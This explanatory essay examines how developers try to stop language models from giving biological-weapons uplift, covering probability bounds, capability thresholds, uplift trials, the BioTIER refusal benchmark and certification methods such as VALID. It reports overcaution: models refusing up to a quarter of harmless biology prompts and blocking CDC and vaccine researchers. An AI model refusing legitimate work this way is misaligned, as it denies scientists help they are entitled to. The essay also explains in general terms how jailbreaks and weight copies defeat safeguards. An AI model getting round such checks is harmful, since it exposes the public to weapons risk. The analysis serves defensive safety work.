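# Making a language model unable to give biological weapons information, whatever the prompt

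## What it means for a model to be unable to give an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Someone types a question or an instruction (the prompt), and the program builds an answer one small piece at a time. The same program can draft a cover letter or explain virology, and its explanations of virology help medical students but could occasionally help someone who wants to cause harm. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, therefore try to withhold the forbidden class, which is the set of answers that would materially help someone make or use a biological weapon.

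Developers would like a worst-case guarantee, which is a limit on forbidden answers that holds for every possible prompt, including those an attacker writes. Whether this is possible depends first on what "unable" means for a program that picks its words at random, with some words more likely than others.

### From a prompt to a probability

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a collection of numbers (billions of them in the larger models) that stay fixed while people use it. Given a prompt, the program runs the text through a long calculation with those weights and arrives at one score, z, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

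pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training is the process that sets the weights. In the first stage, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns biology at this stage, along with the other subjects in the text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, and reward it for refusing harmful requests. After this training, a dangerous question makes the tokens that begin a refusal very likely and the tokens that begin an answer very unlikely. A jailbreak is an input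 that gets around the safeguards, for example by making the answer likely again.

A model trained on demonstrations and ratings to refuse may still be able to answer, because the knowledge usually stays in its weights. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it. They classify this kind of training as mostly suppression, since a better prompt can still bring the knowledge out.

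### Three readings of "cannot"

Rounding aside, an ordinary language model never gives a forbidden answer a probability of exactly zero. Softmax takes the exponential of each token's score, and the exponential of any finite score is greater than zero. Every token therefore has some probability at every step, and so does every string of tokens, even after a request for a soup recipe. This probability can be so small that nobody would ever see the answer. If a forbidden answer is 200 tokens long and each token has a chance of one in a million, the whole answer has probability 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, whereas a trillion attempts every second since the Big Bang would come to only about 4 × 10²⁹ attempts. Requiring a probability of zero can't separate safe models from dangerous ones, because every ordinary model fails that requirement on every prompt.

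Developers can set a token's probability to exactly zero, and many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing the next one. This helps less than it seems to, because a token discarded after one prompt may be the most likely after another.

The probability of a single string is also the wrong thing to look at. An everyday answer of 200 tokens, in which each token had an even chance, has probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and people receive answers like that all day long. There are simply a great many ways to word the same thing. What matters is the total over the forbidden class F, written P(F | x): the chance that the answer to prompt x is any of the forbidden ones. "The model cannot give a forbidden answer" then has three readings:

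- Zero probability: P(F | x) = 0 for every prompt x.
- A stated limit: P(F | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x, where the developer names the small number ε in advance.
- Prohibitive cost: getting a forbidden answer takes more money, time and skill than an attacker will pay.

A stated limit is a guarantee, but ε should be chosen with repeated attempts in mind. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most ε, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. For a million attempts, this bound is about 63% if ε is one in a million, and about one in a million if ε is one in a trillion. The bound holds even if the attacker learns from each failure, because the limit applies to every prompt the attacker could try next.

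A model can be called unable to give an answer if getting the answer from it would take too much effort. Safes are rated in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist a burglar with given tools. Such a claim depends on the attackers as well as the model, and it can stop being true. If an expert team spends weeks finding a method and somebody posts it, others can use it without repeating that work.

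Developers today treat "unable" as meaning that an answer is prohibitively hard to get, whether or not they put it that way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra bases its claim that the model is more robust to jailbreaks on offline tests and a programme of finding and fixing jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time (a classifier is a separate model, or a small probe on the main one, that scores text as permitted or forbidden), a bounty for reporting flaws, and options for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. Planning such responses implies that Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to work. Anthropic says these measures make catastrophic risk from known kinds of weapon "low, but still not negligible".

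### The worst prompt and the average prompt

Suppose a service answers a billion prompts a day and gives one forbidden answer every ten days. Its average failure rate is one in ten billion, which would be excellent for almost any product. But if all of those failures come from the same prompt, and that prompt works every time, the worst-case failure rate is 100%, and anyone who knows the prompt can get the answer. The average is the same in either case.

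Average-case safety is the mean of P(F | x) over the prompts that people actually send. Worst-case safety is the largest value of P(F | x) over all the prompts that anyone could send. The average is a sensible measure for accidental faults, because users don't search for them. An attacker searches for faults deliberately, so the average is a poor predictor of what the attacker will find.

Researchers knew about attacks of this type before they were used on chatbots. Siddiqui and colleagues cite 2013 work by Christian Szegedy and others, which showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture, even though the network did well on ordinary pictures.

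Siddiqui and colleagues therefore argue that developers should separate "capability control" from alignment, the broader effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, which attackers exploit, for example by presenting a harmful request as educational. Capability control means hard limits that hold in any context. Their example is operational guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which would be off limits regardless of who asks or why. They concede that current methods achieve this only imperfectly.

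### Why developers singled out biology

People could also misuse language models for fraud or hacking. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for putting biology first. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons can't do. The material obstacles to making a biological weapon are also shrinking as made-to-order DNA gets cheaper and laboratory kits become more standard, so lack of know-how is a growing share of the obstacles that remain.

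Developers have written this concern into their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to extra safeguards once a model's abilities reach a set level, called a capability threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, compares six companies' thresholds as of May 2025. Several of these thresholds cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

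| Developer | Whom the model would help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass casualty event | Not specified |
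| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Currently available tools |
| Microsoft ("High") | A person with a science education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Not specified |
| OpenAI ("High") | A novice with basic technical training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |

The common element is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available sources. Nearly all the companies require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge for itself what that amounts to. The baseline for comparison, shown in the last column, also matters. If the baseline is today's tools, a new model may always look like a small step, because those tools include last year's models. Using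 the tools of a fixed year avoids this problem, but the comparison becomes more artificial as time passes.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included the screening system it calls constitutional classifiers. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed its threshold. It described the step as precautionary because test results had improved to the point where it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI reasoned the same way a little later. Its *ChatGPT agent* system card rates that product High in biology and chemistry but says the company had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help novices. Its *GPT-5* system card gives the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking the same rating. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,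 Clare and colleagues, 2026) says several companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models would give novices such help.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers new kinds. A model reaches CB-2 when it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, though it finds it hard to be fully confident about whether any model passes the threshold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory virology questions, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long planning tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80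 that Anthropic considers notable.

Anthropic judged the same model to be below CB-2. Biology experts who worked with it gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it as equal to a world leader. They found that it produced few new ideas and that its assessments of plans were too optimistic. Anthropic still restricted access to some dual-use biology, meaning work that serves legitimate science and could also cause harm.

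Much of this depends on judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes how much the CB-2 decision depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it. That complaint is fair, because it is hard to hold anyone to a threshold that has no number.

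### How much do models actually help?

A language model can help people a good deal in planning, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. In Anthropic's trial, participants had up to two days to draft such a plan. Those who had Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher and made fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet. A similar experiment in 2023, with weaker models, found no significant difference.

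Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

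The results were different in the laboratory, where Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this sort, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models running without safety classifiers. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

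So few people finished that the main comparison had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling. People with models did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An earlier pilot by Anthropic also found no uplift, but it had eight participants, and everyone did well on its fairly basic tasks.

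One explanation for the small effect is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that no text conveys. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found another explanation, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces from a supplied set before doing any bench work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with the correct choice, but the notebooks show that only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect new trials could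 find more uplift. That is plausible, but better advice doesn't by itself show that novices would do better in the lab.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that lab inexperience is a poor safeguard. Expert judgement takes years to acquire, they write, but basic techniques take days or weeks, and people wrongly treat the two as the same. The trial gives some evidence against this, because more than nine in ten participants failed to finish the core sequence in eight weeks, with or without a model. Wrong advice from models can't explain the failures in the group that had no model.

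Another objection is that the information already exists in journals and libraries. Uplift accounts for this because it counts only what the model adds. Anthropic replies that the internet is full of contradictory material and can't help someone who gets stuck halfway, whereas a model can. The planning and computer-based studies support this reply, but the laboratory trial supports it only weakly. The evidence therefore supports developers' claim that they cannot rule out meaningful help, but it doesn't show that a novice with a model could build a weapon. The concern also extends to scientists. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

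### Where a barrier can stand

A developer can put a barrier in four places. It can remove dangerous documents from the training data. It can change the weights, either to make the model refuse or to remove knowledge the model already has. It can check the prompt and the answer, and block the answer before it reaches the user. And it can control the account, so that what a person may ask depends on who they are. Anthropic already uses account controls to sell one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply through a verification programme for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

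## Deciding which biological answers are forbidden

The limit P(F | x) ≤ ε is undefined until someone defines F, the class of forbidden answers. A good definition lets a person or a program decide whether any given answer belongs to F, and it picks out the answers that would really help an attacker. These aims conflict. A ban on every answer containing the word "anthrax" is easy to apply, but it would block veterinary advice and history lessons and miss dangerous answers that left the word out. Forbidding whatever would help a terrorist covers the right answers, but no program can apply that rule directly.

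### Topics, constitutions, tiers and uplift

The simplest definition is a list of topics or organisms. US regulators keep a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins they control most closely, and the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls, has its own. A developer that uses these lists gets a definition that outsiders can check. Lists suit known threats best, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Fortune (2025) that the company worried more about people replicating what experts already know than about new threats. But a list also covers the harmless questions people often ask about the organisms on it, and it misses some dangerous methods that work with unlisted organisms.

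Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from a constitution that describes permitted and restricted content in ordinary language. A language model writes example prompts and answers of both kinds, and the developer trains the classifiers to tell them apart. Unlike a list, a constitution can permit a general account of how a virus spreads while restricting detailed laboratory instructions for the same virus.

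A constitution is also easy to revise. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 were diverting many harmless biology questions to a less capable model, so the company rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. The news site Forkast reports that this cut the diversions of harmless questions by roughly 85%. That figure doesn't show whether more of the dangerous questions now get through too. A classifier trained on examples does the actual blocking, so the boundary it enforces may differ from the one written in the constitution.

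A developer can sort biological knowledge into tiers by how much damage it could do and set a rule for each tier. This lets the developer be strict about a small core of dangerous knowledge without blocking whole fields of biology. The forbidden class then depends on the user. If C is the most dangerous tier and D is the tier of sensitive but scientifically useful knowledge, the forbidden class is both tiers, C ∪ D, for the general public and only C for verified scientists. The developer has to state a separate limit for each group, and the scientists' limit is only as reliable as the checks on who counts as a scientist.

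A test of practical uplift comes closest to what developers worry about, but a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes many people weeks of work, and a developer needs a verdict on each answer within seconds. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes such studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Such studies are more useful for checking whether a definition that is quicker to apply puts the line between allowed and forbidden answers in roughly the right place.

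### BioTIER: measuring refusals in both directions

BioTIER is a tiered definition with a test attached, made by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and every prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Content | General public | Verified scientists |
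|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The most dangerous knowledge, such as how to obtain high-risk pathogens | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Detailed research methods with notable potential for misuse | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to dangerous subjects | Answer | Answer |

The prompts vary in tone, length and directness, and some avoid naming an organism, so a model can't do well by refusing every prompt that contains an alarming word. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set are close to dangerous subjects, because mistakes are most likely there.

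Marshall and colleagues gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, without trying to jailbreak them. If the developer's own filter stopped the response, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller language models voted on whether the response contained the substance of what the prompt requested. A partial answer counted as an answer, even with warnings, and vague generalities counted as a refusal. Each model received one score for refusing the 398 prompts in the two sensitive sets and another for answering the 144 harmless ones. The two scores have to be read together, because a model that refused everything would get 100% on the first and zero on the second.

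Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the sensitive prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, refused 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the eight Claude models that refused over 90% of the sensitive prompts. They also refused between about 11% and 24% of the harmless ones.

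SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. The best evidence comes from four models that Marshall and colleagues retested in July 2026, weeks after the first run.

| Model | Sensitive prompts refused, first run | Sensitive prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
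| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of the four models changed by more than about two percentage points on the harmless prompts, or roughly three prompts out of 144. Gemini's refusals of sensitive prompts rose by 28 points, with almost no change on the harmless ones. SecureBio attributes the rise to new blocks in the API, the interface other software uses to reach the model. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became much more permissive on sensitive prompts but answered hardly any more of the harmless ones, since they already answered nearly all of them.

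A developer with weak safeguards can tighten them considerably before the model refuses many more harmless questions. The evidence is weaker that a model can refuse nearly all harmful prompts without this side effect. Gemini refused only 73.5% of them, and every model that refused more than 90% also refused at least a tenth of the harmless prompts. Most of the wrongly refused prompts were close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, so SecureBio expects that defining it more clearly would reduce these errors. That is reasonable, but no model in the test had yet achieved this.

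Some of the apparent failures may be disagreements about what is forbidden. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the sensitive prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. These developers may all have overlooked the same subject, or some of them may not consider it forbidden, and we can't tell which from a refusal score. The models also differed in the kinds of question they refused, with Anthropic's more often refusing conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

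Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a shared minimum definition, since someone refused by one model can try another. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 sensitive prompts. The researchers also warn that developers who use the same definition may all share its blind spots.

BioTIER is an imperfect definition of F because it labels questions, whereas F is a set of answers, and because its prompts are only a sample. Its scoring ignores whether an answer is accurate enough to be useful, so Marshall and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound on access to information, not as a measure of uplift. The scores are also easy to misread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its model 64.6% on the sensitive prompts, second among the 13 models it compares, but more than a dozen of the models that Marshall and colleagues tested scored higher.

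### Rubric grading and the halfway line

BioTIER treats a fragment and a complete set of instructions alike, as long as each contains some of what the prompt requested. Rubric grading measures how much an answer gives away. For each dangerous question, the testers draw up a list of criteria, which are points that a full answer would contain. They count how many criteria the attacker's answer meets, and compare this with the answer from an undefended model, meaning one with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic has used this method to test its constitutional classifiers, with the line at one half. If s(y) is the number of criteria that answer y meets, and s₀ is the number that the undefended answer meets, then

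y counts as a breach if s(y) ≥ s₀ / 2

The comparison has a sensible purpose, because a safeguard can only withhold what the model knows, and a vague answer from a model that knows little isn't evidence of a good safeguard. The choice of one half is harder to justify.

Suppose testers use a harmless stand-in for the forbidden task, such as rebuilding a car engine, and grade answers against a rubric with 20 criteria. The undefended model's answer meets 16 of them, which puts the threshold for a successful attack at 8. If an attacker gets an answer that meets 7, the testers record that the safeguard held.

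For a novice, that may be about right. Someone who already knew 2 of the 16 points now knows at most 9, and any one of the 7 or more still missing could keep the engine from running.

Now suppose the reader is a trained mechanic who already knows 14 of the 16 points and lacks only the correct tightness for certain bolts and the order in which to tighten them. The mechanic can ask for those two points specifically. An answer that gave only them would score 2, far below the line, and would supply everything that was missing. By comparison, an answer with 7 points chosen at random from the 16 would have a 17.5% chance (7/16 × 6/15) of including both.

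The halfway line is therefore more informative about novices than about experts, so it suits Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which is about novices, better than CB-2, which is about well-funded teams. It can also be too strict, because an answer that met 8 criteria would count as a breach even if all 8 were in the owner's manual.

The line also moves when the model improves. If next year's undefended model meets all 20 criteria, the line rises to 10. An answer that meets 9 would then pass, although it counts as a breach this year and is just as useful to the reader. Testers could avoid this by fixing the line at a set number of criteria. They could also mark a few criteria as critical and count an answer that meets any of them as a breach. That would catch the mechanic's answer, but someone has to decide which criteria are critical, and that depends on what the reader already knows.

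### The same answer in different hands

Much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is also used in medicine. SecureBio points out that methods for making vaccines can also be used to engineer and produce dangerous viruses, and that studying how pathogens evolve, which helps countries prepare for outbreaks, could also reveal blind spots in the immune system. Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 report on misuse that beneficial and harmful uses are "often difficult to distinguish", as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

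A classifier that sees only text cannot always tell a vaccine developer from an attacker. If both send the same words and would receive the same answer, the classifier must treat them identically. It will either help the attacker or obstruct the vaccine developer, however well its designers trained it.

A developer can still ask which mistake is worse. Let q be the share of people asking a given question who intend harm, H the expected harm from answering one of them, and C the cost of refusing one legitimate user. Refusing everyone is the better policy when

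q × H > (1 − q) × C

or, rearranged, when H / C > (1 − q) / q. Suppose one person in 100,000 who asks the question intends harm. Refusal is then worthwhile if helping that person would do at least about 100,000 times as much damage as turning away one scientist. Knowledge specific to a mass-casualty weapon could easily pass that test. A routine laboratory technique probably wouldn't, because it adds little to an attacker's chances and many scientists need it. This is the reasoning behind graded tiers, but neither q nor H appears anywhere in the text of the question. The developer has to estimate them, with very little data on how many people would misuse an answer.

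Siddiqui and colleagues' hard limits apply regardless of the user's intent. A classifier could therefore in principle decide membership of F from text, but the limits also restrict legitimate users. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to restrict a broader range of biological information and give it only to approved users, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. By contrast, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers.

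### What a wide line costs

Claude's safeguards against biological weapons blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during an outbreak of hantavirus, a rodent-borne virus that can cause severe disease in people, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, published in July 2026. If the report is right, the safeguards hindered people whose job is to contain dangerous diseases.

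The evidence for this claim is thin, however. The Next Web names no source, gives no details of what the researchers asked or how long the block lasted, and includes no reply from Anthropic. Much of the article is about a Wall Street Journal investigation of chatbots and biological weapons, but the summary of it in CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) doesn't mention the CDC. The outbreak was probably the one linked to the cruise ship M/V Hondius, about which the CDC (2026) issued a statement on 8 May.

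Such a block would be consistent with other evidence about Claude. A forum user called pell, in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The service paused the chat, offered to continue with an older model, and displayed a notice that the extra safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats". This is a single anecdote, but it fits the BioTIER results. Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the harmless prompts in that test, mostly ones close to the boundary, as a question about a vaccine for a dangerous virus would be.

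A low overall false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks, can hide this sort of problem. If a safeguard blocks only one legitimate request in a thousand, but most of the blocked requests come from virologists and outbreak investigators, the tool may be nearly useless to them, and during an outbreak they have little time to find another. Anthropic's revision of its constitution for Fable 5 helped mainly with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Forkast reports that questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to the less capable model.

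## Proving a limit that holds for every prompt

Once a developer has settled on a forbidden class F, they must prove that P(F | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens, which is too many to test one at a time, so the proof has to cover all prompts without examining them individually.

Two methods, domain certification and consensus sampling, prove a limit that holds for every prompt. Both compare the probability of a proposed answer under one model with its probability under others, and withhold the answer if the gap is too large. Neither requires anyone to predict what a jailbreak will look like. Both build on a 2023 method by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak for keeping copyrighted text out of a model's answers.

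### How small the limit must be

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, recommend replacing rules of the form "never output X" with a tolerated error rate, ε, for a specified pattern of use and adversary. If a service answers n requests a year and the developer tolerates an average of one forbidden answer a year, ε is 1/n.

| Traffic | Requests a year | ε for one forbidden answer a year on average | ε for a 1% chance of any in a year |
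|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 billion a day | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last column is for a developer who wants to be nearly certain of a year with no forbidden answers.

These figures assume that every request comes from an attacker with the best possible prompt. If only one request in a million were an attack, a service with a billion requests a day could accept a limit of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. But the guarantee would then depend on an estimate of how many requests are attacks, and a single attacker with an automated script could make that estimate wrong.

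Some recent certificates are similar but cover less. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute rigorous bounds on the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of a given generation setup with high confidence, but it uses a guardrail model to determine what counts as unsafe. The guarantee in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) requires future prompts to resemble the calibration prompts and, according to the paper, does not cover attackers who adapt. Mathematical checking can also prove that a safeguard fails. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied it to three classifiers for toxic language and found holes in all of them, despite their high test scores.

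### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, had narrow services in mind, such as a health chatbot that shouldn't help anyone commit tax fraud. They define two kinds of certificate:

- An atomic certificate covers one answer y. It is a number ε_y such that the system gives y with probability at most ε_y, whatever the prompt.
- A domain certificate covers the forbidden class. It is a number ε such that, whatever the prompt, the system gives each answer in F with probability at most ε.

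The domain certificate limits the probability of the most likely forbidden answer, whereas P(F | x) is the total probability of all of them. Emde and colleagues explain that this total can't be calculated in practice, because the number of answers in F grows exponentially with their length and nobody can describe F exactly. They estimate even the domain certificate from a finite sample of forbidden answers.

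Emde and colleagues suggest a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that gets 10 requests a second and can accept one forbidden answer a year. That would be about right for a limit on the total probability of forbidden answers, but the certificate limits each answer separately. If some prompt gave each of a thousand forbidden answers a probability of 10⁻⁹, the total would be 10⁻⁶, and an attacker who kept sending that prompt at the same rate could get about 300 forbidden answers a year.

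Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. L is a capable general model. G, the guide, is a small model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The algorithm works as follows:

1. L writes a candidate answer y to the prompt x.
2. The program calculates L(y | x), the probability that L gives y after this prompt, and G(y), the probability that G would write the same text with no prompt at all.
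3. The program accepts y if log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a number the developer sets.
4. If y fails the test, L writes another candidate. After T failures, the service declines to answer.

The setting k is in bits per token. If k is 3, L's probability for the answer may exceed G's by a factor of up to 2³ = 8 for each token, on average. The resulting system, M, satisfies

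M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y) for every prompt x.

If y passes the test, the chance that L proposes it in any one round, L(y | x), is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). If y fails the test, the system never returns it. There are at most T rounds, so the total chance that the system returns y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This limit doesn't depend on the prompt x, so no wording of the prompt can raise it.

An ordinary jailbreak is meant to make L very likely to give the forbidden answer, but VALID rejects an answer if L(y | x) is too high. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". VALID may reject the sentence when the prompt instructs L to repeat it, because L is then almost certain to produce it, but may accept it in response to a vaguer question about which animals drink milk. The best an attacker can do is keep the probability just under the ceiling, and then the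 answer will rarely appear.

Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer. The proof still works if the program treats that reasoning as part of the prompt, since the bound holds for any prompt. However, the reasoning often determines the answer, which raises L(y | x), so the program rejects more legitimate answers.

The guarantee also depends on the developer running the test. It no longer holds once someone has a copy of L and can run it without G.

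### What happened in three domains

Emde and colleagues tried the method on three subjects. In each case they trained the guide from scratch, and it was far smaller than L.

| Permitted domain | General model L | Guide G | Samples treated as forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, Bible text and other writing |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109.3 million parameters | News on other subjects, plus the samples above |
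| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million parameters | Answers to non-medical questions |

With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of the permitted samples, 95% of the forbidden samples in each of the three domains had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical domain, the limit for the median forbidden sample was about 10²⁴ times smaller than the probability L gave it after an ordinary prompt. These are strong results for individual answers, but the weakest certificate limits a worst-case guarantee, so an attacker would be more interested in the other 5% of forbidden samples.

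Tighter limits cause more legitimate answers to be rejected. A domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ on the medical samples meant rejecting about 15% of them. On PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research papers, L alone scored 73.4%. Emde and colleagues also scored the test counting a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the full written answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. A service with a billion requests a day would need a limit even tighter than 10⁻¹⁰.

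On medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the system scored 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which sets no limit, and 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute the drop to the guide, G, being trained on PubMedQA. The MMLU answers differed enough from that data that G treated many as foreign. They expect that training G on similar questions would help, but they did not test this. A guide can therefore block an answer on a permitted subject because of the answer's style.

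Allowing L up to five attempts roughly halved the number of permitted answers that VALID rejected at the looser settings of k, and made the bound only five times weaker.

### From one answer to the whole forbidden class

Suppose a forbidden answer has N = 200 tokens and the developer sets k = 3. The factor 2^(kN) is then 2⁶⁰⁰, which is enormous, so the guarantee depends on G(y) being smaller still. If G gives forbidden text 6 bits per token, meaning a typical probability of 1 in 64 for each token, then G(y) = 2⁻¹²⁰⁰ and

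M(y | x) ≤ T × 2⁶⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰⁰ = T × 2⁻⁶⁰⁰.

Nobody would ever see that particular answer. But if the text is a little more predictable to G than k allows for, at 2.9 bits per token, then G(y) = 2⁻⁵⁸⁰ and the bound is T × 2²⁰, or about a million times T. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this bound places no limit on how likely the answer is.

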